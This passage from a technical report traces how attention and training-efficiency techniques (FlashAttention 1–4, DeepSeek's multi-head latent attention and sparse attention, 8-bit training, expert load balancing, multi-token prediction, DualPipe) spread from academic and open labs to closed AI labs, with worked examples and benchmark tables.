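| Software | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 21.0 days |
| Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 11.5 days |
| FlashAttention | 2.7 days | 6.9 days |

The finished models predicted text equally well, as expected when the calculation is the same. Training GPT-2 medium took 1.7 times as much chip time with Megatron-LM, the fairer comparison for a well-equipped lab, as with FlashAttention. That works like a compute multiplier of 1.7, although the saving is in time, not arithmetic. The figure wouldn't carry over directly to a frontier model. Larger models have wider layers, so at the same text length they spend a smaller share of their time on attention and gain less. Longer texts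 increase the gain.

FlashAttention also made it practical to train on longer texts. Training GPT-2 small with it on texts of 4,096 tokens took 3.6 days, less than Megatron-LM needed for texts of 1,024, and the resulting model predicted text better. On Path-X, a test in which a model reads an image pixel by pixel and decides whether a line connects two points, earlier transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than chance (50%). A transformer using FlashAttention scored 61.4%.

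### Versions 2 to 4

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the first version of FlashAttention reached 25 to 40% of the A100's maximum speed, while well-written matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90%. One cause was that version 1 gave each attention head of each text to a single processor, so a model with 16 heads working on two long texts would use only 32 of the chip's 108 processors. Version 2 also splits each text between processors.

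The other main change was to do less arithmetic outside matrix multiplication. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second in its matrix units but only 19.5 trillion elsewhere, so an operation outside those units takes 16 times as long. Version 1 divided the running output by ℓ after every block, while version 2 divides only once, at the end, as in the example above. Together the changes roughly doubled the speed.

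Each new generation of chips then required a partial redesign. On the H100, version 2 reached only 35 to 40% of the chip's maximum speed, according to Dao's lecture slides *Optimizing Attention for Modern Hardware*. For a typical block on that chip, the matrix multiplications take 2,048 clock cycles and the exponentials in softmax take 1,024. Version 3, from 2024, alternates between two blocks, so the chip calculates exponentials for one while it multiplies matrices for the other. It can also use 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise.

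Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, upset this balance. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, published the fourth version in March 2026. They point out that the B200 chip multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but calculates exponentials no faster, so the two now take equally long. Their main remedy is to calculate 10 to 25% of the exponentials on other units, which would otherwise have spare capacity. The software splits 2ˣ into a whole power of two, which is trivial for a computer, and a fractional part 2ᶠ, which it approximates as

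2ᶠ ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For f = 0.5 this gives 1.4141, and the true value is 1.4142. The software then rounds the result to 16 bits, which adds a much larger error than the approximation does.

Version 4 also skips most of the rescaling in online softmax. It updates the maximum only when the correction would exceed a factor of 256. In the worked example, the maximum rises from 2 to 4, a correction factor of about 7, so version 4 would keep subtracting 2. The sum would be 11.48 and the total 354.08, but the output would still be 30.86. According to Dao's slides, this avoids 90% of the rescaling.

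| Version | Year | Chip | Highest reported speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of the chip's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | A100 | – | 25–40% |
| 2 | 2023 | A100 | 225 (whole training run) | 50–73% (attention alone) |
| 3 | 2024 | H100 | 840 | about 84% |
| 4 | 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

Version 4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as the attention program in version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, and up to 2.7 times as fast as one written in Triton. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speed gain of 7.3% over version 4 in 24 tests on the B200, although one of the four kinds of calculation tested became slightly slower. Stashuk and Yu work at Meta, and Shah, who also worked on versions 3 and 4, is at the research company Colfax. Two of version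 4's six authors also list Meta as an employer. The technique began at universities, but company engineers now do a good part of the work on it.

### Through code and libraries to the closed labs

Dao expected the code to matter more than the paper. In *FlashAttention 2*, a July 2023 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he recalled emailing one of his advisers to say so while the group was still writing the paper. According to the hosts, most well-known open models, including Meta's LLaMA, used FlashAttention by the time of the interview.

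A lab can copy the code from Dao's public repository, but it can also get the technique without looking for it, for example through PyTorch. PyTorch includes FlexAttention, a tool that lets researchers write their own variants of attention in a few lines, and more than a thousand public code repositories use it. In *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, the PyTorch developers report that FlexAttention had fallen from about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed to about 60%, and that the gap to the best software was far wider on Blackwell chips. They worked with Dao's group to make version 4 an optional engine for FlexAttention, which made it 1.2 to 3.2 times faster on demanding tasks. They also trained Meta's Llama 3 70B on 64 H100s for 1,000 steps with both the old and the new engine, and the two runs ended with about the same error.

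The techniques also reach closed labs through the chip manufacturer, Nvidia. According to the blog post that accompanied *FlashAttention-4*, its developers worked with Nvidia's engineers to add some of its techniques to cuDNN, starting with versions 9.13 and 9.14. The latest cuDNN performs about as well as FlashAttention-4. Nvidia also teaches its customers tiling and online softmax on its developer blog. A closed lab that updates its Nvidia software therefore gets ideas from Princeton, where Dao now works, even if nobody at the lab has read the papers.

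A lab that gets FlashAttention through a released library has still adopted it, because the lab uses the technique to train or run its own models. But this is weak evidence of the lab's skill in finding and testing new research, since Nvidia and the PyTorch developers did that work. Libraries also make the source harder to trace, because an engineer who calls a standard attention function may not know whose algorithm it runs.

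In the document for its gpt-oss models, OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that both models "leverage the Flash Attention algorithms" to save memory and speed up training. OpenAI had to adapt them slightly, because the 2022 algorithm has no term for the learned number, b, in the softmax of gpt-oss. When softmax is computed block by block, the software can add e^(b − m) to the running sum ℓ just before the final division. OpenAI's statement covers the training of a large model but, as with the other components of gpt-oss, doesn't directly cover the models that OpenAI sells.

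Google's evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and automatic tests select the improvements. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) calls FlashAttention the most common way to implement attention and says that Google's own version is written in Pallas, a tool for programming AI chips. AlphaEvolve made this version 32% faster for an unnamed "highly impactful transformer model" that Google runs at scale on GPUs. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the gain as up to 32.5%. Unlike OpenAI's statement, this one concerns a model in service, though it doesn't show that Google trains Gemini with FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve also shortened Gemini's training by 1%, but it did so by speeding up an ordinary matrix multiplication on Google's own TPU chips.

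For the other large US labs the evidence is weaker:

- **Meta** employs several of the people who develop FlashAttention, so it clearly has the expertise, and its early LLaMA models used the technique. Neither of the 2026 papers by its staff mentions whether Meta trained its closed Muse models with it.
- **xAI**, the maker of the Grok chatbot, appears in the acknowledgements of the FlashAttention-4 blog post, where the developers thank it for computing time. That suggests an interest in the result but doesn't prove use.
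- **Anthropic** has made no known public statement about FlashAttention. In 2023 Dao mentioned Claude, which could then read 100,000 tokens, but only as an example of the demand for longer texts.

Claude accepts texts long enough that Anthropic must have had some way to avoid storing full tables of attention scores. At two bytes per number, a table for 100,000 tokens takes 20 gigabytes for a single head. FlashAttention was free and already popular, but any method that works through the text in pieces would have solved the storage problem, including one of Anthropic's own. Anthropic and xAI probably don't compute attention in three separate steps on Nvidia chips, since the standard libraries offer something several times faster. Neither company has confirmed which method it uses.

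### Why it spread so quickly

Researchers had been trying to make attention more efficient since the transformer appeared, mostly by approximating it. Some methods compare only selected pairs of tokens, and others compress the table of scores. Dao, who had worked on such methods for several years, told Latent Space that people who trained large models tended not to use them. The methods tended to make the model worse. They also were often no faster, even though they did less arithmetic, because moving data to and from memory took most of the time.

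The 2022 paper compares FlashAttention with several approximations on a set of tasks with long inputs. An ordinary transformer scored 59.3 on average. Linformer, one of the approximations, ran 2.5 times as fast but scored only 54.9. FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast and scored 59.8, and its half-point lead over the ordinary transformer comes from random variation in training. Linear attention, another approximation, ran 2.3 times as fast and scored 59.6, so an approximation didn't always lose much quality. But a lab could find out whether a particular one did only by training a model with it, and a result on a small model might not hold for a large one.

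A lab can test FlashAttention in an afternoon by running it and the old attention program on the same inputs and checking that the outputs match, apart from tiny rounding differences. FlashAttention doesn't change the model's design or weights, so the lab can use it with models it has already trained and switch back at any time.

The free code removed the last obstacle, the labour of writing it. Dao said he spent a couple of months on low-level GPU programming to get attention to work, and the developers have had to repeat much of that effort for each generation of chips. In 2023 he hoped that compilers, which translate ordinary programs into instructions for a chip, would do the job automatically within a year or two. *Flashlight* (2025), an extension to PyTorch, now produces FlashAttention-style programs from ordinary code, including for variants of attention that FlexAttention doesn't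 support. But the PyTorch developers still think general-purpose compilers can't easily find the best arrangement on Blackwell, so the hand-written versions remain useful.

FlashAttention's code was available to everyone, so by itself it gave closed labs no lead over open ones, but a private improvement to it could. Google reported a 32% speedup from AlphaEvolve without listing the code changes that produced it, so competitors know the speedup is possible but have to work out how to achieve it themselves.

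### Precursors at Nvidia and Google

FlashAttention came from an academic group but drew on earlier work from industry. Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein at Nvidia published online softmax in 2018. In late 2021 Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google used it to compute attention in pieces, without storing the full table of attention scores. Tiling and merging several steps into one GPU program were much older techniques. Dao's group built its first code on an existing Nvidia attention program, and thanked that program's developer and the two Google researchers. Dao said in 2023 that many of the ideas had already been in the literature.

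Companies had all the ingredients for FlashAttention, but they might not have combined them soon without Stanford. Nvidia had known about online softmax for four years, had its own attention program and had strong commercial reasons to make its chips look fast. Yet in 2022 its Megatron-LM library still took 11.5 days to complete a task that FlashAttention finished in 6.9. FlashAttention trained the language model BERT in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 for the Nvidia software that held the speed record. The margin was smaller there partly because the texts were only 512 tokens long. Google's method reduced the storage that attention needs, but Dao's group noted that every implementation of it they knew of was slower as a result. Their contribution was to see that doing the same calculation entirely in on-chip memory could save both storage and time.

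It is unknown how long the companies would have needed to develop an equivalent method without the paper. Because the pieces were already public, a year or two seems more likely than ten, and some lab may have had an unpublished equivalent in 2022. FlashAttention is therefore good evidence that closed labs use academic methods, but weaker evidence that they depend on them. Dao's group also depended on companies, since it could combine Nvidia's and Google's work only because both had published it, at a time when their researchers still did so routinely.

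## Multi-head latent attention: wide open use, little proof of closed use

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the KV cache. DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024, in the paper on its DeepSeek-V2 model, and several other open labs have since built it into their largest models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not known to have said publicly that they use it. MLA is part of a model's design, so a lab has to train the model to work with it, whereas FlashAttention leaves a model's weights and answers unchanged.

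### One short list per token

In ordinary attention, every head has its own key and value for each token, and the cache holds them all. With MLA, the cache holds one much shorter list of numbers per token, the latent vector, from which each head can derive its own key and value. DeepSeek (2024) gives the equations in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. If h is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters a layer, then for each head i:

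c = D h (down-projection to the latent vector)

kᵢ = Uᵢ c (up-projection to the key)

vᵢ = Wᵢ c (up-projection to the value)

D, Uᵢ and Wᵢ are tables of weights that the model learns in training. In DeepSeek-V3, h has 7,168 numbers and c has 512. The model uses those 512 numbers to compute a key and a value for each of 128 heads, and each key and each value has 128 numbers. The compression restricts what the keys and values can express, but the model learns to keep the information its heads use.

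Rebuilding every earlier token's keys and values each time the model writes a new token would take a great deal of arithmetic. The software avoids this by multiplying in a different order:

qᵢ · (Uᵢ c) = (Uᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c

The software converts the new token's query once and then compares the result directly with the stored latents. Suppose the latent is a single number, 3, and the up-projection is (2, −1), so the key is (6, −3). A query of (1, 4) gives a score of 6 − 12 = −6. Converting the query first gives 1 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = −2, and −2 × 3 is also −6. For another token with a latent of 5, the software computes only −2 × 5.

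The same trick works for the values, because averaging the latents and then applying Wᵢ gives the same result as averaging the values. Engineers call this absorption because the up-projections merge into the calculations before and after them. Each latent the chip reads from memory now serves all 128 heads. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on running the method on Huawei's Ascend chips, points out that the limit on speed then shifts from memory to arithmetic.

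### A separate key for position

Rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys to encode word order, interfere with absorption. If R is the rotation for the distance between two tokens, the score becomes qᵢ · (R Uᵢ c). R changes with distance, so the software can't convert the query once and use it for all the earlier tokens. It would have to convert the query again for each distance or rebuild all the keys.

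DeepSeek therefore separated position from content. The keys that come from the latent have no rotation. Each token also gets one small rotated key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. Each head has a matching 64-number query. The model adds the content score to the position score and divides the sum by √(128 + 64) before applying softmax. The cache holds the latent and the small key, 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer.

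### How much memory it saves

The table applies four designs to a model of DeepSeek-V3's shape, with 61 layers, heads of 128 numbers and two bytes per number.

| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention, 128 heads | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 33 GB |
| MLA | 512 + 64 = 576 | 9.2 GB |
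| One set of keys and values for all heads | 2 × 128 = 256 | 4.1 GB |

MLA needs 57 times less memory than full multi-head attention, but few large models still used full multi-head attention by 2024. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, divided its query heads into eight groups, each sharing one set of keys and values, as *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) notes. MLA needs 3.6 times less memory than that design. Sharing a single set across all heads takes even less memory than MLA but lowers quality.

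MLA makes a model cheaper to run but not much cheaper to train. According to *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025), the model expands the keys and values in full during training, so attention takes about as much arithmetic as in the ordinary design.

### DeepSeek-V2's tests

The DeepSeek-V2 paper separately compares grouped-query attention and MLA with full multi-head attention. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a model with 7 billion weights scored 45.2 with full attention and 41.2 with grouped-query attention using eight groups. A mixture-of-experts model with about 250 billion weights scored 57.5 with full attention and 59.0 with MLA, which needed only 4% as much cache. Raschka considers this result a much stronger argument for MLA than the memory saving alone. But the two experiments used different models, so they don't show how MLA and grouped-query attention compare at the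 same size.

The paper's best-known figure is a 93.3% reduction in the KV cache compared with DeepSeek's previous large model, DeepSeek 67B, which already used grouped-query attention with eight groups. At 16 bits per cached number, DeepSeek 67B needed about 389,000 bytes per token across its 95 layers. DeepSeek-V2 uses MLA and has only 60 layers, so it needs 69,120 bytes at the same precision, which is 82% less. DeepSeek reached 93.3% by also storing the cached numbers at about 6 bits each. MLA itself reduces the cache by 72%, from 2,048 numbers per layer to 576.

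### Uptake by open labs

Raschka lists five open models from other labs that use MLA: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Zhipu AI's GLM-5, Mistral Large 3, Ling 2.5 and Sarvam 105B. Kimi K2 is a larger version of DeepSeek's overall design. Sarvam, an Indian company, used grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-weight model and MLA in its 105-billion-weight model. That fits what colleagues have told Raschka, which is that below about 100 billion weights grouped-query attention seems to work better, or is at least easier to tune.

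Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that MLA at first did worse than grouped-query attention when trained with Muon, a newer type of optimizer. Muon processes the update to a whole table of weights at once. Zhipu's engineers split MLA's up-projections by head and applied Muon to each part separately, which closed most of the gap.

| Design | RACE (reading) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
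|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA, heads updated separately | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| The same, with fewer and larger heads | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

Zhipu concludes that the adapted MLA matches grouped-query attention, but MLA scores about two points lower in reasoning and programming. A lab that cared more about quality than memory could reasonably have kept grouped-query attention.

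The fewer, larger heads in the last row address a different problem, the amount of arithmetic needed to generate text. After absorption, comparing a query with a stored token involves 576 numbers, whereas grouped-query attention needs only 128. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and Zhipu considered that number wrong for other hardware. Zhipu cut the number of heads by a third and enlarged each one, which reduced the arithmetic.

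### Why MLA is harder to adopt than FlashAttention

To test MLA, a lab has to train models of a realistic size, whereas it can try FlashAttention on a finished model. Zhipu's first attempt shows that even a large lab can get a poor result for reasons unrelated to the method.

An existing model can be converted to multi-head latent attention, but this also requires training. The 2026 survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* describes a method for models with grouped-query attention. Engineers rewrite the shared keys and values as if each head had its own, then factor the weights into one common down-projection and a separate up-projection for each head. The model needs further training after this because the factored version is only an approximation.

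The serving software has to change as well. *Vortex* (2026) reports that Nvidia's optimised program for MLA didn't support the shape of the heads in Zhipu's small GLM-4.7-Flash model. The researchers had to use a much slower program for ordinary attention, which produced 1,031 tokens per second on a B200 chip.

Splitting a model across several chips can reverse MLA's memory advantage. With grouped-query attention, a company can put each of the eight groups on its own GPU, which then reads 256 numbers per token and layer. With MLA, all the heads share one latent, so if the company divides the heads among eight GPUs, each GPU has to read all 576 numbers. The company can avoid this by giving each GPU different users, but that means reorganising how it serves the model. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) proposes a variant, grouped latent attention, that is easier to divide.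 The variant matched MLA in quality and ran up to twice as fast as DeepSeek's MLA program in some settings.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA shrinks each token's entry in the cache, but the model still reads every entry for each new token. In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental model that reads only some of them. DeepSeek (2025) explains the method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. A small extra component, the lightning indexer, first estimates how relevant each earlier token s is to the current token t:

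I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The indexer has a small query qⱼ for each of its heads and one key kₛ per token. Each head's weight wⱼ depends on the current token. If two heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the products of their queries with a token's key are 3 and −2, the negative product counts as zero and the token scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8. The model then applies MLA to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, it keeps one token in 64.

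The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, but each score takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers. DSA doesn't shrink the cache, because any token may be relevant later. The software keeps all the latents and also stores the indexer's keys.

DeepSeek added DSA to a finished model in two stages. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where the model's full attention would go. It then switched on the selection and trained everything together on another 943.7 billion tokens. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality, and the new model scored four points higher than its predecessor on one independent test of reasoning over long texts.

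Zhipu used DSA in GLM-5 about five months later, and its second stage needed only 20 billion tokens. Zhipu says DSA cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. It also calls the method "lossless by construction", which overstates it, because the model can't use a token that the indexer fails to select. In Zhipu's own tests on long texts, scores rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on one question-answering benchmark, SQuAD, but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another, HotpotQA.

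Other open labs followed. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, lists the main ones:

| Developer | First model listed | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | DSA |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | February 2026 | DSA |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 2026 | Selects blocks of tokens |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Selects blocks of four tokens |
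| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | August 2026 | Modified DSA |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Modified DSA, combined with another form of attention |

Zhipu, Tencent and Moonshot clearly adopted DeepSeek's technique. It is less certain that the MiniMax and Alibaba methods came from it, because researchers had proposed selecting whole blocks of tokens before DSA appeared.

DeepSeek's next generation also shortened the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes two kinds of layer that mostly alternate. One merges every four tokens into a single entry and uses DSA to choose which entries to read. The other merges every 128 tokens into a single entry and reads all the entries. The most recent 128 tokens also remain available uncompressed. Each entry has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value for every head, so V4 no longer has MLA's up-projections.

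This averages (512/4 + 512/128) / 2 = 66 numbers per token and layer, about 3% of what grouped-query attention with eight groups would need. V4 also stores most of these numbers in one byte instead of two. Including the indexer's keys, DeepSeek puts the total at roughly 2% for a text of a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026), the company had cut the main cache to 890 bytes per token by September 2026, 1/437 of the size in DeepSeek 67B, partly by letting several layers share one cache.

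### What closed labs have disclosed

Anthropic knew about DeepSeek's work. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei praised "particularly innovative improvements" in how DeepSeek-V3 managed the KV cache, which almost certainly means MLA. In a passage quoted by the technology site BGR, he predicted that US and Chinese labs would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". This forecast about the industry doesn't show whether Anthropic would use MLA or already had something like it.

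The most direct evidence about a closed lab's choices comes from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released 15 months after the DeepSeek-V2 paper. It uses grouped-query attention instead of MLA, but OpenAI had less to gain from MLA than DeepSeek did. With eight groups, gpt-oss caches only 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, and a latent of DeepSeek's size would have cut that by 44%. Only half the layers attend to the whole text, so the larger gpt-oss model adds about 37,000 bytes to its cache for each token of a long text. That is roughly half as much as DeepSeek-V3 adds, though the gpt-oss model is also much smaller.

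The timing weakens the evidence further. OpenAI says gpt-oss's training data ends in June 2024, a month after DeepSeek published MLA, so it may have settled the design long before releasing the model. Not all open labs adopted MLA quickly either. Kimi K2, which uses it, came out in July 2025, only a month before gpt-oss.

OpenAI may have tested MLA and rejected it, or never tried it because grouped-query attention was good enough and its serving software already supported it. It may also use MLA in the models it sells but not in gpt-oss. Ease of use would be a better reason for leaving it out than secrecy, since DeepSeek had already published the method. OpenAI wanted outsiders to be able to run gpt-oss on their own hardware, and in 2025 many more programs could run grouped-query attention efficiently than MLA.

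OpenAI and other closed labs may also have had a better method of their own, and companies were trying other approaches. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, released in April 2026, save memory by reusing keys and values across layers. But like gpt-oss, Gemma doesn't reveal the design of its developer's best models.

Ding suspects that the leading closed models don't use sparse attention, and that this may help explain why open models have fallen further behind since mid-2026. The argument rests on a proof about a task in which a model must combine information scattered throughout a text to work out an address, then look up what is stored there. An ordinary transformer can do this in two layers, but Ding proves that a model with a small, fixed number of sparse layers does little better than guessing if each layer selects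 too few tokens.

The proof has little bearing on the models people actually use. For a model with 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V3.2, processing a text of about a million tokens, the limit would apply only if each layer selected fewer than two tokens. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048. According to Ding's results, three such layers are in principle enough to solve the task perfectly, though a trained model might not learn that solution.

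The timing is weak evidence too, since closed labs also have more computing power and different training data. When DeepSeek noticed the gap widening in late 2025, it partly blamed open labs' reliance on ordinary attention, which is the opposite of Ding's explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model closest to the closed ones in early December 2026, uses a form of DSA. Ding also has no direct evidence of what kind of attention the closed models use.

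Outsiders can inspect only the open labs' weights, so the public record would show mostly open labs using MLA and DSA even if closed labs had adopted them at the same rate. Closed labs very probably compress or skip part of the cache in some way, because they serve long texts to huge numbers of users and have the same reasons as DeepSeek to save memory. They are much less likely to use MLA in its 2024 form, which DeepSeek has since replaced.

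## DeepSeek's methods for cheaper training

"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report," published in December 2024, gives the equations for multi-head latent attention and explains how DeepSeek kept down the cost of training V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The report covers 8-bit training, a new way to balance the load across experts, training the model to predict a second token ahead, and a schedule that overlaps communication with computation. DeepSeek had published a cheaper form of reinforcement learning earlier in 2024.

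### 8-bit numbers with a scale for each block

Labs usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and the H800 can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but they cover a narrow range. In the format DeepSeek chose, the largest number is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Software therefore multiplies the numbers by a scale before it rounds them to 8 bits, and reverses the scaling after the calculation:

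scale = 448 / largest absolute value

Standard practice was to multiply a whole table of numbers by one scale, so a single very large value could cause the small ones to round to zero. If the largest number in a table is 896, the scale is 0.5, and a value of 0.001 becomes 0.0005, which rounds to zero.

DeepSeek calculates a separate scale for each small block of numbers. For activations, the intermediate results that pass through the model, a block is 128 consecutive numbers belonging to one token. For weights, it is a 128 × 128 square. If the largest number in the block containing the 0.001 is 0.002, the scale is 224,000 and the software stores 0.001 as 224. The value of 896 now affects only its own block.

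The H800 also lost too much precision when adding up the thousands of products in a matrix multiplication. DeepSeek found that the chip kept only about 14 bits of the running total, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products and applies the scales there. Attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts of the model stay at higher precision.

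DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion weights. The training error of the 8-bit versions stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit ones, which is less than the normal variation between runs. DeepSeek also published a failed experiment, which other labs can now avoid repeating. When it used square blocks for the gradients of activations, which carry the error signal back through the layers, a 16-billion-weight model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

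DeepSeek gives the theoretical doubling of speed but no figure for a whole training run. Nvidia measured speedups of 1.30x for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 1.53x for one with 405 billion, using a simpler 8-bit method with one scale per table. Mixture-of-experts models gain less because more of their training time goes to work other than large matrix multiplications. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports an improvement of about 10 to 25% for these models.

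DeepSeek cites several groups that had already trained language models with 8-bit numbers. It describes its blocks as highly consistent with microscaling, a family of number formats that Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had proposed in 2023. Before V3 came out, Nvidia had announced that its next generation of chips would support these formats. DeepSeek's contribution was to make the idea work on older chips and test it on a very large model.

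### A bias that balances the experts

Left to itself, the router in a mixture-of-experts model may send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold the popular experts delay all the rest. The usual remedy, from Google's work on these models, adds a penalty to the training objective. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form for n experts:

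penalty = λ · n · Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and an even split, the sum times n is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. If every token goes to one expert with certainty, it is 4. The penalty also pushes tokens away from the experts best suited to them, so a large λ makes the model worse.

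DeepSeek replaced most of the penalty with a bias, bᵢ, for each expert. The router calculates a score sᵢ for how well a token suits each expert and picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. It then uses sᵢ alone to weight the chosen experts' outputs. After every training step, the software lowers each overloaded expert's bias by 0.001 and raises each underloaded expert's bias by the same amount.

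Suppose a token has scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 for experts A, B and C, and the router picks two. Without a bias, it would pick A and B. If A has been overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.12, A's total is 0.68, so the router picks B and C. Their outputs get weights of 0.75/1.45 = 0.52 and 0.70/1.45 = 0.48.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced DeepSeek's bias method for balancing experts four months before V3, and found that it improved quality and balance in models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. DeepSeek repeated the comparison on a much larger model and got better scores on most tests. A further experiment suggests that the improvement came from balancing the experts across a whole batch of texts, as the bias does, rather than within each text, as the older penalty did. Balancing across a batch leaves experts freer to specialise.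 When DeepSeek applied the penalty to whole batches too, a 1-billion-weight model ended with an error of 2.253, the same as with the bias, compared with 2.258 with the penalty applied within each text. A lab that already balanced its experts over whole batches would therefore have gained little quality from DeepSeek's bias.

### Predicting two tokens ahead

During pretraining, a small extra module in V3 predicts the token after next. In the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", the main model at "cat" predicts "sat". The module takes the main model's internal representation of "cat", combines it with the actual next word, "sat", and predicts "on". Training minimises both errors together:

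total error = error on next token + λ · error on the token after it

DeepSeek trained V3 to predict extra tokens beyond the next one. It gave the loss for these predictions a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. DeepSeek credits the idea to Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, who published it earlier in 2024. Their version predicted the extra tokens in parallel, whereas DeepSeek's predicts them one after another.

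DeepSeek tested the routing bias and the second prediction separately, each on a model with about 229 billion weights:

| Test | Penalty → routing bias | One prediction → two |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.2 → 46.3 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 → 74.5 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 37.2 → 39.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 66.7 → 67.9 | 70.0 → 70.7 |
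| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 → 67.2 | 67.5 → 66.6 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a nine-point gain in programming amounts to about 15 more correct answers. General knowledge got slightly worse in both experiments.

The module can also speed up the finished model. It predicts the second token, and the main model checks that prediction while computing the next one. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90% of these predictions were right, which gives almost 1.9 tokens per step, and measured that the model ran 1.8 times as fast.

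### DualPipe

Most layers of V3 have 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight machines. A token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts and back, and this took about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek also arranged the chips as a pipeline, dividing the model's layers into 16 successive stages and each batch of text into micro-batches. The last stages are idle until the first micro-batch reaches them, and engineers call such idle periods bubbles.

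DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so a chip can calculate for one while it sends data for the other. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processors for communication. DualPipe also feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends at once, which shortens the idle periods ("bubbles") but requires two copies of the weights.

The table gives DeepSeek's formulas for the idle time with p stages. F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass, W is the time for the part of the backward pass that calculates changes to the weights, and FB is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The example assumes 16 stages, with one unit of calculation for a forward pass and two for a backward pass, including one for W. It also assumes one unit of communication per pass, so F = 2 and B = 3. FB is also 3 because the overlap completely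 hides the communication, leaving only the three units of calculation.

| Schedule | Idle time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B, the usual schedule | (p − 1)(F + B) | 75 |
| ZeroBubble | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 45 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W) | 21 |

DeepSeek reports that it hid nearly all the communication but doesn't time a full run with and without DualPipe. In 2026, Nvidia's engineers trained a model of V3's design on H100s with their own "DualPipe-like" schedule. Communication between experts fell from 30–40% of the training time to under 5%. If everything else had stayed the same, training would have been about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The real gain was probably smaller, because reserving 20 processors for communication made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient.

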